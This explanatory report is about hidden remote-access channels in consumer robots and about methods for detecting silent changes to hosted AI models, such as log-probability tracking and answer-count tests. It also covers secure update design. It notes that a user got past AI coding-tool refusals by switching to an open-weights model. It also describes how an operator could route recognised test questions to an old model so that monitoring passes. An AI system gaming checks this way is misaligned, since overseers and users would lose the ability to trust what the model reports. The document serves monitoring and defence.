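Analysing firmware also doesn't show what happens on the vendor's side of the connection. An analyst can learn that a robot will accept a root login from a server, but not who holds the password or how often anyone has connected. On a product like Ana's, where the server runs the language model, this method can't examine most of the behaviour. The next update can make the analysis obsolete.

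Someone who suspects hidden hardware has to dismantle the product. The US specialists reportedly found the radios in the inverters this way, and Mayoral-Vilches dismantled the G1, whose sealed casing hides its electronics. An unexpected antenna or SIM card is hard to explain away. But software tunnels leave no trace on a circuit board, and many chips have a built-in radio, so there is no separate part to find. Dismantling can also ruin an expensive machine, and people usually do it to only one or two units, which may differ from a later batch.

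Testing in a shielded place, as Ruter did in a mine, detects the mobile traffic that a home router misses. Once rock or metal has shut out every other signal, any transmission must come from the product, and testers can see which radios it has and what it tries to connect to. But the shielding also cuts the product off from its server, so a function that needs an instruction from the server won't activate during the test. Most buyers also lack a shielded site and a spare product to test.

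The methods work best together. If dismantling a device reveals a radio, the researcher can examine the traffic to find out what it transmits. If the traffic includes an odd connection, the researcher can search the firmware for the program responsible. If all four methods find nothing, the device may still have a channel, but one better hidden than Yarbo's.

### AI makes the search cheaper

Until recently this work took specialists days or weeks for each product. *From Skynet to AI Agents*, published in April 2026 by the security firm IOActive, describes the consumer-robot study that exposed HOBOT's unsigned updates. The researchers gave an AI agent each robot's name and access to it, but no documentation or earlier research. People guided the agent and stepped in when its tests reached a vendor's cloud. The agent found 38 flaws in three robots, 16 of them critical.

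One of the three, the Hookii Neomow robot lawnmower, had an open debugging service that gave root access to anyone who connected. The mower's stored credentials, which were the same on every mower, led to the vendor's message server, which still had its default administrator login. From there the agent listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could command any of them. IOActive estimates that mapping such a chain would have taken a team days in 2017, and that a consultant with AI tools can now cover in hours what used to take weeks.

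IOActive sells robot security assessments, and these times are its professional judgement, not the result of a side-by-side trial. The flaws were also easy to find, since most were missing login requirements. The results are good evidence that AI can find a channel with little effort when its builders didn't try to hide it, but they are little evidence of whether AI can find one that was carefully hidden.

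AI coding tools that help owners examine their devices can also help intruders, which is presumably why AI companies restrict them. In November 2026 users complained that the restrictions were blocking people who wanted to examine their own property. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user who reported losing his OpenAI account after using its coding tool, Codex, to study Samsung televisions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code described warnings and refusals when they tried to decompile software, which means turning a finished program back into code a person can read. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that the blocks were largely accidental, that Codex does not prohibit reverse engineering and that a fix was under way.

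These are users' own accounts, and they don't show how often the tools refuse. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar blocks, got around them by using GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. So for now, an owner with the right hardware and some skill can do this work without the big companies, while an owner who depends on a commercial assistant may or may not get help on a given day.

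### Hidden on purpose, or badly made?

Yarbo's engineers installed the tunnel deliberately. They picked the program, gave it root access and scheduled its restart. It is still unclear why the company kept this from owners, or whether anyone used the tunnel for anything besides repairs.

Much of the Yarbo evidence points to carelessness. A company that wanted private access to people's gardens would probably have guarded the password, but Yarbo left the same weak password in every machine, where strangers could find it. The Go1 is similar. US Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called its flaw "an intentional and dangerous breach", but a spy would gain little from a web page that showed the cameras to everybody else as well. Makris himself told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance backdoor or whether it was "sloppy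 architecture, sloppy programming". A company could also deliberately make a backdoor look like a beginner's mistake so that it would be easy to deny. The code can't rule this out, so the argument is weak without other evidence.

Yarbo's support staff denied that they could do things that the tunnel made possible. Perhaps they didn't know, as support staff often don't, but a customer couldn't tell whether they were mistaken or lying.

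Investigators could in principle get better evidence. Kohlmann's explanation of the file-restoring program implies that it protected all the robot's critical files, so a list of the files it watched would support or undermine his account. A tunnel would be hard to explain as customer support if it had a misleading name, stopped sending data when somebody started recording traffic, or was shipped only to certain countries. Design documents and internal emails would show whether anyone proposed telling customers and who decided against it, but it would probably take a court or a regulator to get them.

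The most useful record would be a list of every past remote connection, compared with customers' requests for help. If the two matched, Yarbo's account would be hard to doubt. Yarbo would need to explain any connection to a robot whose owner had never asked for help. But Kohlmann wrote in May that the company would "gradually" bring remote access under audit logging, which suggests that its earlier records are incomplete or were never made.

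## How can anyone tell from outside that the AI has changed?

Makris found Yarbo's tunnel by reading files on the mower, but nobody outside the vendor can read the files on the server that answers Ana. Outsiders can see only its answers. Suppose Ana asks the robot about her sore throat on Monday and it suggests honey in warm water. On Friday she repeats the question word for word, and it suggests lozenges. She wants to know whether someone changed the robot in between.

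Comparing two answers to the same question can't show whether an AI has changed, because an unchanged model's answers vary too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, when the software should always pick the most likely token, the probabilities shift slightly between identical requests. This is partly because a server processes many people's requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the arithmetic.

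*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the problem as a statistical test. Let P be the distribution of the system's answers before a certain date, meaning the list of possible answers with the probability of each, and let Q be the distribution afterwards. The test assumes that P = Q and measures how surprising the collected answers would be under that assumption. Strictly, two systems are the same only if P and Q match for every possible question. Nobody can ask every question, so a tester has to hope that a change shows up in the few she asks. That hope is reasonable when somebody retrains or compresses a model, because this usually alters nearly all the weights at once, but much less so when the change is one added line about lozenges.

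### Reading the model's probabilities

Companies that run large models usually sell access through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some of these interfaces can return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the token the model chose. The probabilities are given as logarithms, so 0.6 becomes about −0.51. These log-probabilities contain more information than the answer does. A model that opens its reply with "Hello" 60% of the time and one that does so 55% of the time will often give the same answer, but their log-probabilities differ on every request.

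In the test that Chauvin and colleagues designed, the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply with its log-probabilities, and does this ten times. Later she repeats the whole procedure. For each token that turned up in either batch, she averages the log-probability before (a) and after (b). If a token is missing from one reply's list, she fills the gap with the lowest value on that list. Over n tokens, the distance between the two batches is:

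S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

S is never exactly zero, even for an unchanged model, so she needs to know how large it gets by chance. She pools all the readings, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculates S again. She repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as it was for the original groups. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a change.

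A small invented example shows why the number of readings matters. Imagine three readings before and three after, with two tokens in the list.

| | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50, −0.52, −0.54 | −1.58, −1.60, −1.62 |
| After | −0.70, −0.72, −0.74 | −1.28, −1.30, −1.32 |

The average for "Hello" moves by 0.20 and the average for "Hi" by 0.30, so S is 0.25. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three. The real split gives 0.25, and so does the same split with the groups swapped, because the formula ignores which group came first. The other 18 splits mix old and new readings and give only about 0.08. Two of the 20 splits are therefore as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three readings before and three after, so even this obvious shift misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With ten readings before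 and ten after, there are 184,756 splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/184,756, about one in 92,000.

### How well it works

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five small models whose weights anyone can download and made 58 altered versions of each. They retrained some briefly, added random noise to others and deleted part of the weights in the rest. They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

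| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Correct answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods differ little in accuracy, and their margins of error overlap, but their costs differ enormously. Log-probability tracking was also more sensitive to deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the quiz detected deletions only when one weight in 16 was gone, and the comparison of wording only when half were.

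All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which takes little compute because it retrains a model through a small add-on. On the smallest model, one LoRA training step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one ordinary step. This matters because someone might use LoRA to make a modest change to a model's tone or opinions.

Chauvin and colleagues then ran the test every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints belonging to ten companies (an endpoint is one model at one company's address). With hourly testing, raising an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year. They therefore flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

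Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven companies, a little under one a year per endpoint. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

No company confirmed any of this. In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues had written to some of the companies where they had already seen signs of a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI answered that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one flag looks trivial, because at the company Chutes the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably after a superficial edit to the program that splits text into tokens. Still, the strict rule makes it unlikely that many of the 37 flags arose by chance, and given what Nebius said, the total is quite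 believable.

The main weakness of this method is that it depends on access the company may not give. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells many companies' models, only 23% returned log-probabilities. A company can switch the feature off, or refuse requests for very short replies, as OpenAI began doing in September 2025 for some of its models on OpenRouter.

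### Questions with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which doesn't need log-probabilities. It looks for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

If a model's internal score for token A exceeds its score for token B by g, the odds of A over B are e^(g/T), where T is the temperature. When the scores tie, the odds are even at any temperature. Suppose slight retraining then raises the gap from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1 the odds become 1.01 to 1, which nobody could distinguish from a tie without asking tens of thousands of questions. At a temperature of 0.001 they become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so token B almost never appears. If retraining had instead cut a clear lead for A from 1 to 0.99, A would still win essentially every time at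 that temperature, and the tester would see no change. At low temperature, a tester can therefore detect very small changes with questions that leave two tokens nearly tied, but almost never with other questions.

Exact ties between top-scoring tokens should be very rare, but computers round their numbers and the scores vary slightly from one request to the next, so near-ties are common. To find them, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 companies. They found at least one such prompt on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying more and adjusting the requests for models that reason before they answer.

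Monitoring used five near-tied prompts per endpoint, with 50 answers to each as a reference and three new answers to each collected later. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because if the prompt is still a perfect tie, all three will agree a quarter of the time by chance. All five prompts will do so together only about once in a thousand rounds, so it helps to use several.

This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of downloadable models and cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only text cost about thirty times as much, $67 a year, and reached 0.88.

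They had also tried the method on live services, checking 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, and eight endpoints changed. The hosting company Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes, recording that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This makes the test the better supported of the two field tests, though only one change has such solid confirmation.

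### Counting ordinary answers

Ana can't set her robot's sampling temperature, so a method that uses ordinary answers fits her situation better. Miao, Huang and colleagues developed one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) for people who buy access to a model through a reseller and suspect the reseller of substituting a cheaper one.

When language models are asked to pick a number or a colour at random, they give some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. Miao and colleagues' method relies on this pattern. They ask five "pick one" questions 50 times each and compare the answer counts with a stored set of 1,000 answers per question from the model's official source. The comparison uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts depart from what a single shared distribution would produce.

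Suppose a robot picked blue 35 times out of 50 last month and 20 times out of 50 today. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the expected count would be 27.5 both times. For blue and not-blue in each month, the test divides the squared difference from the expected count by the expected count. The four results add up to 9.09, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. With the same proportions but only ten answers each time (7 and 4 blue), the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence of a change. The method then combines the p-values from the five questions so that a large difference on one question can count even if the other four look normal.

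Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models, with one secretly standing in for the other. In the four cases they examined most closely, 50 answers per question led to the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and a full check of 250 requests cost less than five cents. But a different system prompt or setting could also trigger the alarm when the model was the same. This is a nuisance for someone trying to catch a dishonest reseller, but closer to an advantage for Ana, who also wants to know about a rewritten prompt. She can't tell from the test, though, whether the model or the prompt changed.

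The same ambiguity appears in a system that runs continuously. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests at each check and compares the replies with an earlier batch, using a shuffling test like the one above. When the researchers swapped the model, its version, its numerical precision or the software running it, the monitor detected the change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

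In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A correct alarm can therefore have an innocent cause. Another host, DeepInfra, set off the alarm at nearly every check during November 2025, which suggests that some services change too often to provide a stable baseline for comparison.

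### What companies disclose

Outsiders would not need to look for indirect evidence of changes if companies labelled their systems reliably. OpenAI has come closest, with a field in its replies that is supposed to identify the set-up that produced each one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels over two months, using six model names and always sending the same request from the same account. Even the steadiest of the six names, a dated version that users would expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of replies. OpenAI has since marked the field as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

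Frequent label changes don't necessarily mean that the model itself kept changing. Log-probability tracking found no changes on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025. One of those endpoints was a dated version of GPT-4o that later returned 129 different labels in the survey by Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies cover different months, but the label probably also changes with differences in hardware and software that barely affect the answers. If so, it is of little use for detecting important changes.

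Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure more broadly in their Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026. They answered 29 questions about each of nine companies that develop models, using only public documents and ordinary access. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's 22 points are a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's, because companies without a public chatbot could earn only 35.

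Most importantly, an outsider cannot confirm at any of the nine companies that the model answering her requests is the one the company tested for safety. The companies do run such tests, and seven of them publish figures, but those reports mostly refer to a model family, such as "GPT-5", rather than an exact version. Anthropic names the exact version, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its figures are the highest results across several internal versions. None of the seven companies with their own chatbots discloses which dated version the chatbot is running.

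Some of the paper's smaller counts are inconsistent. In the text, four of nine companies document changes in how an existing model behaves, but the scoring code beside that sentence is 3/9. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, six receive three points out of four. But only Together AI qualifies for the point on numerical precision, and only Replicate for the point on identifying each deployed model by a hash, so Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Groq can have earned at most two.

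The totals for the nine developers do add up, and these slips don't affect the zero, which Abraham and Bucknall tried to disprove by searching for counterexamples. But only one person did the scoring, with a co-author checking the evidence afterward, so another rater might assign a few points differently.

Terms of service may also restrict outsiders who want to fill the gap with their own tests. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, only three of the nine companies permit benchmarking, which means measuring a model's performance and publishing the results. That count depends on a strict reading of the terms, because only Cohere, among the other six, prohibits benchmarking by name. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

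In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models under such a clause, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the reasons. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat a university researcher, let alone a customer who tests her robot by asking it to pick a colour. Abraham and Bucknall would rather not depend on such tests alone, and propose requiring companies to disclose changes that exceed set thresholds.

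### Changes that the developer itself missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the company's own systems made Claude worse. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread the load increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so a few users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

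Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The other sometimes made the software that picks the next token drop the most likely candidate, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed most of its fixes between 2 and 12 September and finished on Amazon's cloud by 18 September. Anthropic said that the tests it relied on were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong.

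An outside monitor might not have done much better at the start. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong place, a tester who sends 250 questions should expect about two to be affected, far too few to noticeably change her results. In the worst hour, she should expect 40. The methods above are much better at detecting a small change that affects everyone than a large one that affects hardly anyone.

A second case shows that where the tester looks also matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding assistant and related products in March and April 2026. It first lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It then introduced a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to the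 system prompt to keep replies short. That instruction passed weeks of internal testing but was later found to lower scores on one coding evaluation by 3%.

The model behind the programming interface was unaffected throughout, so log-probability tracking there would have detected no change, even though people using the product could tell that something was wrong. Ana's robot is also a product in this sense. A toy company could use these methods to check whether its supplier had replaced the model, but the results would not cover the prompt, notes and filters that the company adds.

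The idle-session bug also shows that questioning a model can miss behaviour that appears only under a condition the tester does not know. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss this general limit for deliberate tampering.

Deliberate concealment is harder still to detect. A company that recognises the test questions can send them to the old model and all other questions to the new one. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that asking questions can reveal unintended changes, but cannot prove that a system is unchanged if its operator has tuned it to pass. They advise making test questions look like ordinary use and sending them from different accounts and places. The only outside methods that avoid this problem, such as having the hardware sign a statement of which software it is running, need the company's cooperation.

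### What the owner of a sealed device can do

A consumer robot usually has no programming interface for its owner, who can only talk with it. This rules out the cheapest and most sensitive methods of detecting a change.

| Method | What the tester needs | Can Ana use it on her robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An interface that returns probabilities | No |
| Near-tied prompts | An interface that accepts one-token prompts and a temperature setting | No |
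| The company's own version label | An interface that returns one | No |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short text replies per check | Hardly, by voice |
| "Pick one" questions | 50 answers to each of five questions | Yes, with patience |
| Recording traffic | A router or computer that the traffic passes through | Yes, but it shows connections and not the model |

Ana's best option is to replay fixed questions. She has to start before she suspects anything, because answers collected after the change can't serve as a baseline. She could record the questions once and play them from her phone, so the speech recognition gets the same sound each time. Each question should start a new conversation. If the robot lets her turn off its memory, she should do so for the test, because its notes about the family grow every day and could change the answers by themselves. At ten seconds a question, the full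 set of 250 would take about 42 minutes, and few people will do that more than once.

She needs fewer questions if she asks about what worries her. Suppose she asks what to take for a sore throat 20 times in January and the robot never names a brand. In March she asks another 20 times, and it names the same brand of lozenge in six of its answers. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The test checks for only one kind of change. It would miss a false note about her doctor if she ran it with the memory off, and it would miss changes on any subject she didn't think of. But a vendor would have trouble recognising it as a test, because people ask robots about sore throats anyway.

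Two owners can also ask their robots the same questions on the same day and compare the answers. This is one of the few ways to notice that a vendor treats one household differently from the rest, although robots with different personalities or memories will answer somewhat differently anyway.

Network traffic provides a little more evidence. A download of several megabytes followed by a restart probably means new firmware, and a connection to an unfamiliar address might mean that voice data now goes somewhere else. If the vendor swaps the model on its own server, the addresses stay the same. But if the robot contacts a new address on the same day that its answers shift, Ana has a much better reason to ask the vendor what happened.

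She should send the vendor the questions, the answers and the dates. A complaint that the robot "seems different" is easy to dismiss as ordinary variation, as Anthropic found with the early reports in 2026. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

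## How can a device be built to refuse unauthorised or unrecorded changes?

By replaying her questions, Ana can at best learn that her robot has already changed. The robot's designers can make it check each change before accepting it, and can arrange for every change to leave a record that the vendor cannot erase without detection. The most common safeguards check changes but don't create such a record.

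### Checking the software at start-up

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommends that equipment makers build devices that block unauthorised changes to their firmware, detect any that get through and recover from them quickly. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains that protecting firmware matters because it runs beneath the operating system, where an intruder can persist without ordinary security software noticing.

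The factory writes a short program and the vendor's public key into a part of the chip that nobody can change afterwards. When Ana switches the robot on, this program runs first. It checks the signature on the next program, called the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the firmware in the same way. Engineers call this sequence secure boot. If an intruder without the vendor's secret key alters the stored firmware, the robot will not start the altered version.

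The robot should also check an update as soon as it arrives. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, calls an update "authorized remote code execution", since the vendor is running a program of its choice on somebody else's machine. The robot still needs the start-up check, because an intruder who already has some access could swap the file after the robot has approved it.

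In the IETF's design, the vendor signs a short accompanying document, the manifest, rather than the firmware file itself. The manifest contains the file's hash, so one signature protects both. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, also requires the manifest to give the file's size, its format and where the device should store it, and recommends including codes for the vendor and the model. Without a model code, an attacker could send the robot a correctly signed file meant for another of the company's products, which would probably break the robot.

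A common manifest format would let small vendors reuse code that many people have examined. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved one as a proposed standard, but *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), which defines the format, was still a draft in June 2026, four versions after the one the IESG approved.

If a check fails, the robot needs other software to run, either a second copy of valid firmware or a small recovery program that only downloads a new version. The recovery program is better than a factory copy of the firmware because it does less and so brings back far fewer old flaws.

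Designers normally do not update the bootloader after the sale, because a failed update could stop the device from starting. Its method of checking signatures therefore has to last as long as the product. Moran recommends that unchangeable start-up code use signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and reports that researchers' worst-case estimate in 2021 was that such forgery would be possible by about 2030. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists 3,309 bytes for one of the standard types of these signatures, against about 70 for a common older type. A robot with 16 megabytes of storage can easily hold the larger signature, but the vendor has to choose the signature type before it sells the robot.

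### Keeping out old versions

A vendor's signature on old firmware stays valid even after the vendor releases a newer version that fixes a flaw. An intruder who has kept a copy of last year's flawed firmware can offer it to Ana's robot, wait for the robot to install it, and then use the flaw. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

A sequence number in the manifest prevents older updates from being reinstalled. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any update with a lower one, even if its signature is valid. For example, a robot running number 41 will reject number 37.

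A rule that a device accepts only newer versions does not fully protect a robot that has been unused for a year. If the robot is running version 30 and the current version is 41, an intruder could still install version 35, which is flawed. Moran and colleagues therefore allow the vendor to put an expiry date in the manifest. Checking that date requires a trustworthy clock, which many cheap devices lack. An app could instead show the date to the owner and ask for confirmation, since people usually know what day it is. When a vendor stops supporting a product, its last update should carry no expiry date.

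An intruder who controls the connection can also withhold news of a new version from the robot. The Update Framework, an open design for securing software updates, counters this by having a server sign, at short intervals, a new statement of what is current. The robot cannot force the update through, but it can detect that the statements have stopped. In one deployment, run by Thomson Reuters (2026), the statement in place on 9 June was due to expire on 16 June, so a computer relying on it would detect the problem within about a week.

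These protections also have drawbacks for owners. Moran and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a device for features A, B and C, only for the manufacturer to remove A in an update. A sequence number prevents that owner from going back to the earlier version. Moran and colleagues also treat reading the firmware to find flaws as a threat, and propose encrypting the update file to prevent it. If Yarbo had encrypted its robot's software well, Makris might not have found the tunnel.

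### Splitting the signing key

The defences described so far depend on the vendor's secret key, which an attacker can misuse without copying it. If the vendor signs updates on a server connected to the internet, an intruder who takes over that server can have it sign a hostile update, even if the key never leaves a protected chip. Samuel (2010) examined popular update systems and found that none had a principled way of coping with a stolen key. That work led to The Update Framework, which was designed on the assumption that keys will sometimes be compromised.

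Its main remedy is to require several signatures. Say three people each hold a key, the robot accepts an update with any two of their signatures, and each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. A thief can then forge an update only by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The risk falls from one in 20 to about one in 138. Requiring all three signatures would reduce it much further, but a single lost key would then block every future update, including urgent repairs. The table is also based on a separate 5% chance that a holder loses a key.

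| Rule | Chance that a thief can forge an update | Chance that lost keys block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The calculation depends on the thefts being independent. If there is also a 1% chance that one break-in exposes all three keys, perhaps because they are kept in the same office, the risk that at least two of the three are stolen rises to about 1.7%. Keeping all three keys on one server gives almost no more protection than using a single key.

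Sigstore, a free service for signing software, divides signing authority among five key holders, and by default three of them must sign. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the original five creating their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. They came from four organisations, so no single employer could supply the three signers needed.

The Update Framework also uses separate keys for separate jobs. The root keys, which their holders should keep offline, are used only to specify which other keys are trusted. Another set is used to approve the files. The key used to sign the frequent statements of which version is current has to stay online, where theft is most likely, so its role is limited. Someone who steals it can hide new versions for a while but cannot install anything.

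Not everyone who adopts The Update Framework uses its protections. It permits a single key for everything, although its specification calls that insecure. In the Thomson Reuters deployment, the root needed one signature from one person. That may be reasonable for what the company distributes, but a customer told that a product "uses The Update Framework" should ask how many signatures it needs and who holds the keys.

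Uptane adapts the framework for cars, and its standard mentions connected consumer devices as another possible use. It uses an image repository, which holds the approved firmware, and a separate director server, which decides which vehicle should install which file. A vehicle that performs the full check confirms that the two servers agree, so an intruder has to compromise both to install their own software.

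None of this protects against code inserted before signing. Moran and colleagues describe malware on a developer's computer that adds itself to each new firmware file. If all the key holders sign whatever the build system gives them, the hidden code will have all the required signatures. Uptane's standard leaves this problem to other tools.

Splitting the key does not restrain a vendor that holds enough of the pieces, because it can give the same instruction to every employee who has one. Under a two-of-three rule, the vendor must hold only one piece, and the other two must belong to parties it cannot direct, such as a testing laboratory and a consumer organisation.

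One key could also belong to the owner, since only her signature is evidence that she wanted the change. Moran and colleagues consider it a security problem if anyone except the owner or the owner's contracted operator can change a device's behaviour without approval, because that person has gained a power they should not have. By this standard, an ordinary robot vacuum has a security flaw by design. In an earlier document, however, Moran expects connected devices to update without their users' involvement, because many have no screen and automatic repairs reach far more of them.

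The two positions are easier to reconcile if the robot treats its parts differently. The manifest lists where each file belongs, so the robot can use it to decide whose permission a change needs. It could accept a repair to its Wi-Fi software on the vendor's signature alone, but require a second signature from Ana's phone before replacing the software that controls the microphones or the listening light. A vendor could still describe an unwelcome change as a repair, but without Ana's signature it could change only the parts that the robot lets the vendor update alone.

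### A public log of every update

Split keys don't let Ana check whether her robot received the same update as everyone else's. In Uptane's design, the director chooses files for individual vehicles. This is useful when cars contain different parts, but it could also be used to single out one driver. A transparency log makes such targeting visible. It is a public list that a vendor can add entries to, and outsiders can detect if any entry is later deleted or altered.

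The log uses a hash tree. Suppose it contains eight updates, A to H. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results together in pairs (AB, CD, EF, GH), then hashes those four results together in pairs (ABCD, EFGH), and finally hashes the last two together into a single hash, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any update would change the root.

Ana's robot has just downloaded update C and wants proof that C is in the log. It does not need the other seven updates.

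| Step | Hash that the robot receives | Hash that the robot computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | C, from the file itself |
| 1 | D | CD |
| 2 | AB | ABCD |
| 3 | EFGH | The root |

If the result matches the signed root, C is in the log. Each hash in the proof doubles the number of updates covered, so a log of eight updates needs three hashes and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) needs twenty. At 32 bytes a hash, the proof for a log of about a million updates takes up 640 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged, so the operator cannot remove an entry unnoticed.

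Suppose the vendor prepares special firmware for Ana's robot alone. If the vendor leaves the file out of the log, the robot finds no valid proof and refuses to install it. If the vendor adds the file, anyone watching the log can see two different builds of what should be a single version, and can ask why. The vendor might try to avoid this by giving Ana's robot a private copy of the log with its own signed root. To prevent that, the robot can require signatures on the root from several independent organisations, known as witnesses. Each witness signs only after checking that the new tree extends the one it saw before, so the vendor would need the witnesses' help to maintain a false copy.

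The log makes the special update visible but does not block it. The robot will install the file once it is logged, and an observer may notice days later or never. The log also contains only hashes, so someone needs the firmware itself to find out what it does. The sender can get around the log by giving everyone the same file, with an instruction that runs only on the robot with Ana's serial number. Every household then has the same hash, and the targeting can be discovered only by reading the code.

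Logs of this kind already work at a large scale. Major web browsers refuse website certificates without proof that they were logged, and Google publishes the hashes of its Pixel phones' system software in a log. OpenSSF lists npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code, as users of Sigstore, which has a log called Rekor. Consumer robots such as HOBOT's are well behind this technology, and HOBOT's update service did not even check signatures.

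### Proving what a distant server is running

Azdoufal made all his changes to Hollister's Eiliko on the company's servers, so even a perfect record of firmware updates would not have included them. To cover server changes as well, the robot has to check the server before it sends a question.

A device can use remote attestation to refuse unauthorised or unrecorded changes. The IETF's RFC 9334 (2023) defines three roles: a machine that has to prove what it is running, a verifier that checks the proof, and a party that relies on the verifier's result. For example, Ana's robot could be the party that relies on the result, and the vendor's server could be the machine that has to provide the proof.

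1. The server's processor hashes each piece of software as it loads, and stores the results where later software cannot overwrite them.
2. The robot sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old answer.
3. A protected part of the processor signs the stored hashes and the random number with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
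5. If they match, the robot encrypts Ana's question with a key that belongs to that server. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The hashes come from protected hardware, so hostile software cannot simply report the old ones, as it could with the version number in Ana's settings menu. A forged reply to the robot's start-up message would also fail, because the stranger's machine could not produce a valid proof.

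A customer can also use attestation to check a device. In one approach NIST describes, the vendor stores a signed record of a computer's parts in the computer itself. The buyer compares this record with the actual parts on delivery and can do a similar check later.

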